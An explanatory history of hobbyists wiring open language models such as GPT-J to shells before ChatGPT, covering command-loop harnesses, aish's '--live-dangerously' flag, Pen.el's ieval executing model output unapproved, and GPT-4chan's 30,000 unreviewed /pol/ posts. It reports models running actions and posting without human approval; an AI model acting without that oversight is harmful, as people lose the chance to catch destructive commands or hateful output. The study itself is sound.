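# Open language models connected to the command line by hobbyists, and what early unattended runs showed

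## How a program that continues text comes to run commands

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces more text. A shell, such as bash, is a program that runs typed commands, for example to list the files in a folder or delete one of them. From 2021, hobbyists outside the AI companies connected the two, using models that anyone could download. The shell ran the model's text as commands.

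Connecting a language model to the command line takes very little code. Establishing what happened afterward is harder, because few people kept records and several of the best-known cases involve models that ran on a company's servers. How much a case can show about models acting without a person watching depends on which model produced the commands, where that model ran, and whether a person approved each command first.

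### What the model does

Most of the early downloadable models were base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests. OpenAI trained GPT-2, for example, simply to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). GPT-J-6B, the model at the centre of much of the hobbyist work, works the same way. It came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord in 2020.

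Strictly, these models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

An ordinary program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the developers adjust the model's numbers, called weights or parameters, to lower −log p for the token that came next, averaged over hundreds of billions of tokens. GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

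The program usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it over more of them. When the probability is spread over several tokens, the same request can produce a different command on each run.

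A program that continues text is not designed to give correct answers. EleutherAI warns on GPT-J's model card, the page that documents the model, that the most likely next token often does not produce the most accurate text, and recommends that a person curate or filter the output before releasing it. That advice was about offensive or false prose, but it matters even more when the output is a command to delete files.

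Such a model produces commands because its training text contained a great many. EleutherAI trained its models on the Pile, more than 825 GiB of text. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists the Pile's 22 sources, which include the code-hosting site GitHub, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and chat logs from a support channel for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. When the blogger minimaxir gave GPT-J the prompts he had earlier tried on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, GPT-J did worse on most of them but far better at writing code, which he attributed to the Pile. His published examples were Python functions he had selected by hand, so they show what GPT-J could produce on a good attempt but not how often it did.

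### Models to download and models to rent

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", even when the developer withholds the training data or the code. An API model stays on its company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. GPT-3 was an API model. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* recounts that OpenAI did not release the trained model in 2020 and offered access through web calls instead.

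A model behind an API and a model on a private disk work alike when connected to a shell, since both take in text and return text. But a company that runs an API can log requests, refuse some of them, or close an account, while nobody else has that control over a copy of the weights on a user's own disk. Users valued this for ordinary reasons. In the FreeBSD forum thread *AI Hello World*, a self-described non-programmer running GPT-Neo at home liked having help with small pieces of code without depending on a remote service that someone else could switch off.

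Before December 2022 the main choices were these:

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019, in stages | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Modified MIT licence |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | MIT licence (2.7B) |
| GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
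| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| OPT | Meta AI | from May 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | Non-commercial; largest model on application |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | up to 176 billion | Licence that forbids listed uses |

The MIT and Apache licences let people use, alter and sell what they download with few conditions. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full because it first held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November. In its post on that release, OpenAI discussed propaganda, spam and phishing, which do harm through text that people read, but did not discuss text that a computer would execute.

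EleutherAI gave safety research as its main reason for releasing weights. According to the group's history of its first year, its first models, the two GPT-Neo models, had sat on members' hard drives for months, and the group did not expect much interest in models that small. By that July, they had been downloaded more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models.

OPT was only partly open. Meta AI let people download the smaller versions, but SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the company would give the 175-billion-parameter version only to academic researchers and people in government, civil society and similar bodies. A hobbyist with no institution was therefore unlikely to get it. By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access and 668 had received it, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022).

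The field also changed quickly during 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February, but by December it was in a three-way tie for sixth, by EleutherAI's own count.

### Whether the weights fit

A licence to use a model is worth little to someone whose computer cannot hold it. To generate text at a tolerable speed, the weights have to sit in fast memory, preferably on a graphics card, and the space they need is a multiplication: the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. For GPT-J at 2 bytes each,

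6,053,381,344 × 2 = 12,106,762,688 bytes, or about 12.1 GB.

Storing each weight less precisely takes less room. The files that people published for GPT-J confirm the sums:

| Storage per weight | Calculated size | Published file |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (4 bytes) | 24.2 GB | 24.3 GB |
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 12.1 GB | 12.1 GB |
| 8 bits (1 byte) | 6.05 GB | 6.18 GB |
| 4 bits (half a byte) | 3.03 GB | – |

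The 32-bit and 16-bit files are both versions of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* on Hugging Face, and the 8-bit file is hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit*. The size in the 4-bit row is only a calculation. A real file would be slightly larger, because compressed weights need some extra numbers to turn them back into usable values.

Running the model takes a little more memory than storing it. For each token in the text, the program usually keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of GPT-J's 28 layers to avoid recomputing them. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 459 kilobytes per token, or 0.94 GB for the longest text GPT-J can handle. This agrees with InfoQ's report that Aran Komatsuzaki, one of GPT-J's two developers, told a user who asked about hardware that the model could in principle run on anything that holds "a bit more than 12GB".

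In practice users often needed more. One who ran the developers' own code on a graphics card measured about 45 GB, then about 22 GB after changing a setting that had made the software reserve memory in advance. The 22 GB is roughly what 4 bytes per weight would take, and would just fit on a 24 GB Nvidia RTX 3090, a top consumer card of the time. Another user hoped to run the 8-bit file on an 8 GB card, but memory use climbed to 9 or 10 GB. Speed was also a problem, and minimaxir thought GPT-J needed a TPU, a specialised Google chip that people rent by the hour, to generate text at a reasonable pace.

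By the same multiplication, GPT-NeoX-20B at 2 bytes per weight needs 40 GB, the entire memory of one of the data-centre cards on which Black and colleagues trained it. The largest versions of OPT and BLOOM need about 350 GB. So in 2022 a person with one good gaming card could run GPT-J or a smaller model, or GPT-NeoX-20B with heavy compression. GPT-Neo was the easy option. In *AI Hello World*, a forum user installed a few packages and ran a few lines of Python, which downloaded the 10 GB model automatically.

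### The command loop

A model on a graphics card still only produces text. The part that acts is the harness (some call it scaffolding), an ordinary program that sends text to the model, extracts a command from the reply and runs it. If the harness also returns the command's output to the model and asks for the next command, it is a command loop. In outline:

```
1  BUILD     transcript = explanation + examples + task + "$ "
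2  GENERATE  ask the model to continue the transcript
3  STOP      halt generation at the first line break
4  EXTRACT   command = the new text, minus stray spaces
             if command is "exit" or empty, end the run
5  APPROVE   if approval is on, show the command to a person
             if the person refuses, end the run
6  EXECUTE   output = what the shell returns for the command
7  APPEND    add command, output and a new "$ " to the transcript
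8  TRIM      if the transcript is too long, drop its oldest output
9  REPEAT    go to 2, unless the turn limit is reached
```

The dollar sign matters in step 1 because many shells print it when they are ready for a command. A base model isn't trained to obey requests, so the harness can't rely on asking it for a command. Instead, the harness can supply text that a command is most likely to follow, such as a terminal session that ends with a dollar sign. Examples also help. Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B gained far more from five worked examples than GPT-3 and FairSeq models of similar size did, though their tests covered language and knowledge, not shell commands.

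In step 5, the approval step, a person must accept a command before it runs. This step may be a single "if" in the code. If it is switched off or was never written, the run is unattended, meaning that actions take effect without a person approving each one. (This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which is a training method.) The model and the text it receives are the same in both cases. The harness determines whether a run is attended, so readers can't tell from a report that names only the model.

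In step 6, the shell runs each command with the permissions of whoever started the harness, so a command written by the model can delete any folder that person can delete. Careful builders therefore put the shell in a container, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. This limits the damage from a bad command but does not improve the commands the model writes.

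Step 8 is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. GPT-J's window holds 2,048 tokens, which must fit the explanation, the task, and every earlier command and output. The model keeps nothing else between turns, so the transcript is the only record of what has happened, apart from changes on the computer's disk. A crude harness that drops the oldest lines will eventually drop the task, and the model will then continue a terminal session with no stated purpose.

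Terminal output fills the context window faster than prose does because much of it is columns padded with spaces. GPT-J uses GPT-2's method of splitting text into tokens, which spends more tokens than necessary on runs of spaces. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues added single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. They intended this for source code, but it also reduces the number of tokens in a directory listing.

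Two shell tools from before ChatGPT, aish and Pen.el, are built on small programs of roughly this kind, as is aquarium, a loop that its author left running.

### Two turns of an invented run

The following task, files and replies are invented to show the steps. Suppose that the harness begins with this transcript:

```
# A Linux terminal. Commands follow the $ sign.
# Task: count the lines containing ERROR in the log file.
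$
```

In the first turn, the model continues the text with `ls`, the command that lists files, and a line break. The harness then stops the model. If approval is on, a person sees `ls` and accepts it. The shell runs the command and returns two names, `app.log` and `notes.txt`. The harness adds the command, the names and a new dollar sign to the transcript.

The model's input now includes the real file names. In the second turn, the model produces `grep -c ERROR app.log`, which counts the lines in `app.log` that contain `ERROR`. The shell returns `7`, and the harness appends this number to the text. The run ends when the model produces `exit` or reaches the turn limit.

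The loop let the model use the first command's output to write the second. With a tool that turns one request into one command, the model would have had to guess the file's name. A loop also gives the model a chance to recover from errors. If the shell had returned an error message, it would have gone into the transcript, and corrected commands often follow error messages.

### Why the harness has to cut the model off

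Without step 3, the same run goes wrong in a way that is easy to miss. In the text a base model learned from, the line after `ls` is normally a list of files, so a model left to continue makes up a list, such as `error.log` and `server.log`. It then writes a dollar sign, the command `grep -c ERROR error.log`, and the answer `12`. The transcript looks like a finished job, but no command has run and `error.log` does not exist.

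Models routinely made up output for code that had never run, even when they had no shell. The user in *AI Hello World* gave GPT-Neo the first line of a Python function meant to return a string backwards. The model completed the function, added a line to test it on a sentence about pie, and then wrote the heading "Output" with the whole sentence beneath it. Tracing the code by hand shows that it would print only the letter "y".

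GPT-J did the same. One user asked it to continue a program that trains a neural network, and it followed the program with a line from an interactive Python session and a table of numbers as the supposed result. The same user gave it a conversation between a human and a bot. GPT-J wrote both parts, ended the conversation, and then wrote versions of it in German, Spanish and Portuguese.

If the harness passes the whole continuation to the shell, the shell will treat the invented file names as commands too. Most will fail with an error, but any invented line that happens to be a valid command will run. Generating a long passage and keeping only its first line avoids this risk but is slow. The user who gave GPT-J the conversation with a bot had code that generated 128 tokens each time and discarded everything after the first line break, so each line took 10 or 11 seconds.

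Stopping at the line break cuts off everything after the first line of a multi-line command, such as one that writes a short program into a file. A harness can instead prompt the model to put the command between two agreed markers and stop at the second one. This works only if the model reliably produces the second marker, and with a base model the builder has to use examples to ensure that it does.

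### A terminal with no computer behind it

Days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a demonstration circulated in which the model imitated a computer. Jonas Degrave described it on the blog Engraved, crediting the idea to Frederic Besse, and Willison (2022) linked to it on 5 December in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*. Degrave told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and to reply only with what the terminal would show. He then typed the commands himself, so although the demonstration looked like a model operating a computer, it was close to the reverse.

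ChatGPT's replies were good. It gave a working directory and a list of files, and it "created" a file and later reproduced its contents. Given a short program, it returned the first ten prime numbers. It also reported that the machine had no graphics card but did have an internet connection. Degrave used that connection to reach an imagined copy of ChatGPT's own website, questioned the assistant there, and finally had it imitate a Linux terminal too.

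ChatGPT only imitated a Linux machine, running on OpenAI's servers with no shell attached. The person wrote every command, and the model made up every output. No commands ran, so none needed approval. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) described the result as the illusion of a Linux system.

Two details in Degrave's account indicate that ChatGPT was not running the commands. His prime-number program, which he had deliberately made compact and slow, took 30 seconds on his laptop but about 10 in ChatGPT. He joked that the virtual machine was the faster computer, but the model probably never did the calculation and just produced ten very familiar numbers. When asked to look up the current version of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, over the imagined internet, ChatGPT returned 1.12.1, which dated from August 2022. A real lookup in December would have found version 1.13, released in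 October. Degrave was puzzled that the number was so recent, since he understood the training data to end in September 2021, whereas Hackaday took it as a sign of when the model was trained.

Longer sessions became inconsistent. On 4 December another user stored the letters A, X, T and H in four files called a, b, c and d. A command to print and sort all four gave the right answer. A slightly different command, which printed some of the files twice, gave "AA", "CT", "B" and "HD", as though the model had mixed the files' names with their contents. The model generated a plausible reply afresh for each command, using only the conversation so far, whereas a disk returns the same bytes each time.

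Three arrangements can therefore leave almost identical text on a screen:

| Arrangement | Source of the commands | Source of the outputs | Effect on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command loop | Model | Shell | Real |
| ChatGPT as a terminal | Person | Model | None |
| Base model without a cut-off | Model | Model | None, unless the harness runs the text |

A pasted transcript or screenshot cannot show whether the shell or the model produced the output. Better evidence comes from outside the model's text, such as the harness's log of what it sent to the shell, a file that still exists afterwards, or a record of network traffic. Without these, output that is very hard to invent can serve as evidence. For example, a session might fill a file with random bytes and print its checksum, a long number computed from the file's contents. Anyone who has kept the file can recompute the checksum, and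 a model that was only continuing text will almost certainly have got it wrong.

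## Shell tools built with open models before ChatGPT

Almost none of the early shell tools left evidence that settles what ran, such as a harness log or a file on a disk. Their developers left code, documentation, a few mailing-list posts and the notes from one conference talk. These show fairly clearly what people built, and a little less clearly which models they used. Most of the tools started with one of OpenAI's API models. Those that used an open-weight model at all usually did so as a second choice.

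The idea is older than GPT-J. *GPT.sh*, by the developer shorwood, used GPT-3 to turn plain English questions and requests into shell commands. Its repository dates from 27 December 2020. A similar tool called aish followed four months later and attracted enough attention that other people recorded its mistakes.

### aish

River, who had keys to the private beta of OpenAI's API, wrote aish to turn a task described in ordinary words into a Linux command. It used GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The MetaFilter post *~> how about a nice game of chess* (2021) linked to the tool on 19 April 2021. The open model GPT-J did not come out until June.

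River's harness relied on five examples. Ahead of each request it placed five descriptions of tasks, each with the command that performs it, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. In an invented version with only two examples, the model would receive this:

```
Request: show today's date
Command: date

Request: count the lines in notes.txt
Command: wc -l notes.txt

Request: find all files here bigger than 1 GB
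Command:
```

A good continuation is `find . -size +1G`. The examples show that the answer should be a single Linux command with no explanation, but they give the model no information about the computer's files, disks or programs.

Some of River's own requests worked. According to Hackaday's *AI Makes Linux Do What You Mean, Not What You Say* (2021), aish could find files above 1 GB. When asked to email the "Rickroll" music video to Jeff Bezos, it produced a plausible command and what looked like the right address.

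Other requests failed. When River asked for an image of three giraffes, the result was blank. Downloads also went wrong, and in one recorded case GPT-3 invented the link. Web addresses have a predictable form, and GPT-3 had no way to check whether a file existed at the one it wrote. Hackaday was most uneasy when aish suggested which hard drive to format, and was relieved that it waited for River to confirm.

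Without that approval step, some of these mistakes would have done much more harm than others. An invented link usually produces an error message, unless someone has put a file at that address. A blank image wastes a few seconds, but formatting the wrong drive erases its contents.

An approval step only helps if the person can read the command, though, and people ask for a command because they don't know it. For instance, in an example not taken from aish, `find . -size +1G -delete` deletes files larger than 1 GiB. `find . -delete -size +1G` contains the same words but deletes everything in the folder, because `find` processes its arguments from left to right. Few people who need help listing large files would notice the difference.

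In the post quoted on MetaFilter, River disclaimed any attempt to persuade people that aish was a good idea. The documentation carries a warning and describes a flag, `--live-dangerously`, that removes the approval step.

Using aish with the flag on is an unattended run, but a person still typed each request and was presumably at the keyboard when the command ran. This is very different from a command loop that keeps choosing its own next command overnight.

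River could not simply let everyone use aish, because OpenAI reviewed applications before developers could open them to the public and charged for use of the model. GPT-J had neither obstacle, and River later added support for it, warning users to expect "much worse results". aish reached GPT-J through a hosting service that ran open models on its own machines, and River only suggested that someone might use a local copy instead.

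So an aish user who chose GPT-J still depended on somebody else's server, although GPT-J's licence let anyone set up another one.

River's warning is a little surprising, because minimaxir had found GPT-J far better than GPT-3 at writing code. OpenAI's tests support this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), GPT-J solved 11.4% of Python problems with one attempt at each, while GPT models solved almost none and Codex, OpenAI's model for code, solved 28.8%. River may have had Codex in mind. Shell requests may also be a different sort of task. The Python problems describe exactly what a function should do, whereas "email the video to Jeff Bezos" leaves most of the interpretation to the model, and GPT-3, which was much larger, was probably better at that.

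### Pen.el

Shane Mulligan's Pen.el was a much bigger project. It added language models to Emacs, a text editor that users can reprogram in Emacs Lisp while it is running. Many Emacs users also read email and run a shell inside it, so a model connected to Emacs can reach most of what they do on the computer.

In *Help building Pen.el (GPT for emacs)*, Mulligan (2021) asked the Emacs developers' mailing list on 30 June 2021 for help with Pen.el, which he had begun four months earlier. He feared that Copilot, a closed coding assistant that GitHub and OpenAI were developing together, would draw programmers away from Emacs. He wanted a free alternative in which people could see and share the prompts.

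Pen.el turned each prompt into an Emacs Lisp function that other code could call. One function returned a list of tennis players, and another answered questions about software. People could also call these functions from the shell. NL·SH, a part of Pen.el, generated shell commands from requests in ordinary language.

In mid-July 2021 Mulligan offered the list a web page about NL·SH as a "clear demonstration" of what he meant, but said in the same message that he was still working on integrating GPT-J. The demonstration therefore almost certainly used an OpenAI model, most likely GPT-3. Two days later he called GPT-3 the only standardised service he could design for, and said he would ask the EleutherAI community for help with hosting a free model.

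By 22 October, the project's GitHub page, as archived by the Wayback Machine, described Pen.el as a package for models such as GPT-3 or GPT-J (Semiosis, 2021). Mulligan published his tools under the name Semiosis. Pen.el therefore probably gained GPT-J support between July and October. From then on, a user could in principle have had GPT-J write shell commands inside Emacs, but there is no known record of anyone doing so.

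It is also doubtful that Mulligan ran GPT-J at home. He told the mailing list in July that Pen.el was completely private only for someone who had downloaded EleutherAI's model, but in a talk that November he described language models as too large to run privately. When a listener asked about size, he put GPT-3 at about 170 GB and said that running such models took a very large computer, according to the notes published with *Imaginary Programming* (Mulligan, 2021). Others had found that GPT-J would fit on a single top gaming card. If Mulligan had already been running it that way, he would surely have mentioned it.

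Other people had trouble getting Pen.el to work. Jean Louis, the first on the mailing list to try it, declined to use Mulligan's OpenAI key for privacy reasons and applied for his own. His installation then failed because a library was missing. Mulligan then packaged everything with Docker, which runs programs in containers, but Docker did not work on Jean Louis's operating system.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU Project and Emacs, asked for something concrete, and Mulligan sent a link to a recording of a terminal session. On 26 July, Mulligan quoted Stallman as replying that he had looked at the page and had no idea what it meant.

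Mulligan built the container to make installation easier, not as a safety measure. It would still have kept a bad command away from most of the user's files. But Semiosis' *Pen.el* describes a later version in which the container shares the clipboard and some of the user's folders with the rest of the computer, so a command could damage anything in those folders.

### Emacs code that ran the model's reply

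One part of Pen.el executed a model's text with no approval step. The code survives because Mulligan put it on his slides for EmacsConf, a conference for Emacs users, on 7 November 2021. There, Mulligan (2021), in *Imaginary Programming with Emacs*, presented a command called `ieval`. Lisp's ordinary `eval` runs a piece of code and returns the result. `ieval` asks a language model to imagine the result instead. On the slides it works like this:

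1. `ieval` converts the user's code into text.
2. It places the text in a prompt about imagining the evaluation of Emacs Lisp, and sends the prompt to the model.
3. It takes the first reply.
4. It passes the reply to a function called `eval-string`, which runs it as Emacs Lisp.
5. If an error occurs, it ignores the error and carries on.

The fourth step turns the model's text into a value the rest of the program can use. Usually this is harmless. If the model replies `10`, Emacs evaluates `10` and gets 10. But Emacs Lisp can also delete files and start shell commands, and the code on the slides doesn't check for that. If a model had replied with an instruction to delete a file, Emacs would have tried to delete it.

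Pen.el normally shows several results and asks the user to pick one. As with aish, a programmer can remove the human step by adding a few characters. In Pen.el, the setting `:no-select-result t` skips the choice, and `ieval` includes it.

The prompt on the slides lists Codex as its model. So in November 2021, public code ran an API model's output on a user's own computer without approval, although it ran Emacs Lisp and not shell commands. Pen.el also let users choose another model, so someone could have tried the same thing with GPT-J.

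The model's answers were not very reliable. In one of Mulligan's examples, a function named `double-number` has the body `(x * x)`, which is not valid Emacs Lisp and would produce an error in real Emacs. Read as x times x, it would return 25 for an input of 5. The model returned 10, an answer evidently based on the function's name rather than its code. Another function, defined only by its name, was supposed to return the colour code for "watermelon" but returned one for purple.

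Mulligan wanted functions that a programmer could use before anyone had written them, and he recommended the approach for jobs such as faking a web service's reply during testing. In the discussion after the talk, he said people should probably look at generated code before running it. One listener was horrified that anyone would execute code straight from GPT-3, and compared it to downloading a script from the internet and running it unread. Mulligan's live demonstration then failed, apparently because of a change he had made to the library.

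### Chann.el

Pen.el's documentation also lists Chann.el, a tool that sounds relevant to a history of unattended runs. Semiosis describes it as a way to channel personalities "from the matrix to control your computer". Taken literally, this means a language model plays a character and operates the computer.

No other description of Chann.el is known. It is unknown which model it used, whether it ran shell commands, and whether a person had to approve them. Its date is also uncertain. It does not appear among the pinned and recently updated projects on the Semiosis page of October 2021, and Mulligan's slides from November do not mention it. The surviving documentation that lists it also mentions Glide, an image generator that OpenAI published in December 2021. Chann.el may therefore date from 2022 or later, but this is weak evidence, because a small tool could have been part of Pen.el for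 months without having its own page.

Another part of Pen.el, Apostrophe, let users talk to imagined versions of real people, and Mulligan demonstrated it with two actors and a film director. Chann.el might have let such a character press keys or run commands, or it might equally have only simulated doing so. Pen.el included a browser for websites that do not exist and terminals in which the model invented every output, a year before people did the same with ChatGPT. The same list of features includes a tool for imagining the future states of a computer. Given these other features, the phrase "control your computer" does not establish that Chann.el gave characters real control.

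The documentation also lists keeping a human "in the loop" as one of the project's aims. This suggests a person would have approved Chann.el's actions, but `ieval` shows that Mulligan did not always apply the principle to his own code. Chann.el can't be counted as a case of an open model running commands, though it is a lead for anyone who can find its source code or ask Mulligan about it.

### A small model trained on Bash

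Both aish and Pen.el steered general models with text, while reshinthadith changed a model's weights to make *BashGPT-Neo*. It is a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, fine-tuned (trained further) on pairs of English descriptions and Bash commands. The pairs came from a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which teams built programs to translate English into Bash. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition.

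A fine-tuned model has already learned the format, so its prompt doesn't need examples, which would use part of the context window on every request. BashGPT-Neo's 125 million weights take up only 0.5 GB at 4 bytes each, so it could run on an ordinary laptop without a hosting service or an expensive graphics card.

Of the tools whose workings are known, this one most clearly combines an open model, a user's own computer and the shell. But it only writes commands. The model's page gives a few lines of code for loading it and describes no harness to run the commands. The page is undated, and it reports no test scores that would show whether the commands were any good.

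Tools built on Codex had better documentation. Microsoft's *Codex CLI*, a sample project for its 2022 Build conference, suggested a command when the user typed a request and pressed Ctrl+G. Microsoft warned users not to run anything they didn't understand. The tool also had an optional memory for earlier requests, and Microsoft cautioned that if the model wrote a wrong script and the user left it in that memory, the model was more likely to write it again. A Codex CLI user could notice this and clear the memory, but when a loop runs unattended, nobody is there to remove the mistakes that stay in its transcript.

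### The missing log

No dated log of an open model running shell commands unattended before December 2022 has come to light on Reddit, Hacker News, LessWrong or X, or in EleutherAI's public discussions. The closest known example is a toy that used an OpenAI model, which Mandis published on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (Mandis, 2022) describes a tool that answers questions about the user's own computer. The model writes a script to find the answer, the tool runs it immediately, and the model writes a reply from the output. Mandis called running the script this way completely reckless and told people not to use the tool.

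| Tool | Model | Where the model ran | Did a person approve each command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT.sh (December 2020) | GPT-3 | OpenAI's servers | Unknown |
| aish (April 2021) | GPT-3, later also GPT-J | OpenAI's servers; for GPT-J, a hosting service | Yes, unless the user set `--live-dangerously` |
| NL·SH (by July 2021) | Probably GPT-3 at first; GPT-J possible later | Probably OpenAI's servers at first | Unknown |
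| `ieval` (by November 2021) | Codex on the slides | OpenAI's servers | No, but it ran Emacs Lisp |
| Chann.el (undated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BashGPT-Neo (undated) | Fine-tuned GPT-Neo | The user's computer | It only wrote commands |
| Codex CLI (2022) | Codex | OpenAI's servers | Yes |
| Mandis's toy (December 2022) | GPT-3 | OpenAI's servers | No |

Even so, someone probably tried it. The loop takes a few dozen lines of code, the weights were free, and aish already offered both GPT-J and a switch that turned off approval. A hobbyist who combined these casually had no particular reason to write it up. Anyone who mentioned it may well have done so on Discord, where EleutherAI's volunteers talked and which search engines don't index.

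There is also reason to think that such runs did not get far. GPT-J could take ten seconds to produce a line on hobbyists' machines, and terminal output quickly filled its context window. River expected its commands to be much worse even when each one answered a fresh request from a person, and a loop would have had to string many of them together. People are unlikely to blog about an evening of wrong file names and error messages, so one would expect a lack of reports whether few people tried or many tried and got nowhere.

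We can't tell from later recollections alone which of these possibilities is true. Someone who remembers leaving GPT-J in charge of a terminal in 2021 may be right, but people easily confuse GPT-J with GPT-3, or a run with approval with one without, and these details matter. An account is only anecdotal without a date, the model's name and some record of the commands.

The surviving code and documentation are good evidence of what the builders had in mind. The `--live-dangerously` flag shows that River expected some users to want commands to run without approval, and the warnings show that he and others understood the danger. The code and documentation don't show how often anyone used the flag. Pen.el had 256 stars on GitHub in October 2021, but people can star a project without installing it.

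The known failures are also the ones somebody was watching for. A blank picture of giraffes is easy to spot, but a command that changed the wrong file without reporting an error might have gone unnoticed for weeks, and by then the file's owner would have had little reason to suspect a language model. Posts on a public forum are harder to miss because strangers read them, complain and keep copies. GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that posted to a forum in 2022 without anyone approving its messages, is therefore much better documented.

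## Open models that posted online without approval

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, revealed that he had let GPT-4chan post on the message board 4chan for several days. The model had a posting account but no command-line access.

People can post on 4chan without registering, and nearly all post anonymously. Kilcher chose its board /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", which is notorious for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories. He fine-tuned GPT-J on a dataset of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from more than 3.3 million threads, written between June 2016 and November 2019. The dataset came with the paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). The project took about three months, according to a review of the affair in The Gradient (2022) by Andrey Kurenkov, a PhD student at Stanford.

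### How the bots were connected

The Next Web reported that Kilcher built the board's thread structure into the system so the model could reply to a thread in the style of a /pol/ user. A separate program, which Kilcher never released, then posted the reply. That program did the same job as the harness in a command loop, but it sent the model's output to a website instead of a shell.

4chan makes posters solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Anyone can skip it by buying a 4chan Pass for $20. The pass also lets the buyer post through proxy servers that hide where a connection comes from. Kilcher needed only the pass, according to Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked*.

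He was pleased that the model could discuss events from long after its training data ended. The posts it was answering probably gave it the facts it needed.

The first bot, whose posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, made about 1,500 posts in its first 24 hours. Kilcher ran nine more alongside it for the next 24 hours, and they made about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. He then switched the first bot off, made some changes, and ran the bots for another day. By the end they had posted more than 30,000 times in some 7,000 threads.

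At 15,000 posts a day, a new one appeared about every six seconds. Nobody could have read and approved them at that rate, and no account of the project describes anyone trying to. It is unclear whose machines the model ran on, though the code Kilcher published was for running it on a server. It did not run on OpenAI's machines. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of use, and argued that the company would have banned Kilcher for trying to use it that way.

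### How the board noticed

Users became suspicious because someone from the Seychelles was posting all over the board, about once a minute, day and night. They started threads to work out who it was. Some guessed it was a bot, but others suspected a government agent or a team of people. One user thought the poster must be human because it had mentioned a wife.

The best clue was a large number of blank replies. On 4chan a person can post a picture with no text, and the model had evidently learned from such posts to leave some replies blank. But the bots couldn't attach pictures, so those replies contained nothing. Mellor (2022) described this in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* as the one mistake that gave Kilcher away. A person approving each post would have caught it within minutes.

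Once users on /pol/ knew about the first bot, they began to accuse each other of being bots, but most did not realise that nine others were running. Kurenkov noticed that even users who had correctly identified a bot did not mention language models. Kilcher had originally planned a paper on the Turing test, in which a person has to tell a machine from a human, but he dropped the idea. The results would have been hard to interpret because strange and incoherent posts are normal on /pol/.

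### The dispute over harm

Kilcher had uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where Cramer, posting as KCramer, objected in *Decision to Post* to how he had used it. She said she could understand training a model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it make 30,000 unfiltered posts, for which she held Kilcher responsible. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, called the posting an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them probably teenagers, and said no ethics board would have allowed it.

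Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber and that this was a prank. He told Vice (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022) that his bots were milder than the rest of the board, he had limited how long they ran, and nobody on 4chan was hurt. He repeatedly asked critics for one concrete case of harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words could not also have caused.

No one produced such a case, and several critics thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, said the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. Anna Rogers, another AI researcher, compared hateful text to passive smoking, whose damage builds up and is hard to trace to any one source. The comparison seems fair, because if the bots did push a reader of an anonymous board further into extremism, neither Kilcher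 nor his critics would probably find out.

That does not show that such a reader exists. /pol/ received around 150,000 posts a day, and much of what the bots wrote was probably close to what people there would have read anyway. But Kilcher went too far in saying that nobody was affected beyond some confusion about the Seychelles. For a day his software wrote over a tenth of the posts on a public forum, and it left users distrusting one another after it stopped.

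Cramer, one of the critics, gave the model harmless text four times, got offensive or conspiratorial output three times, and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, and her prompts were not /pol/ threads. It was possible to count the toxic posts directly, because Kilcher had logged the bots' exchanges and offered the logs to AI researchers who contacted him.

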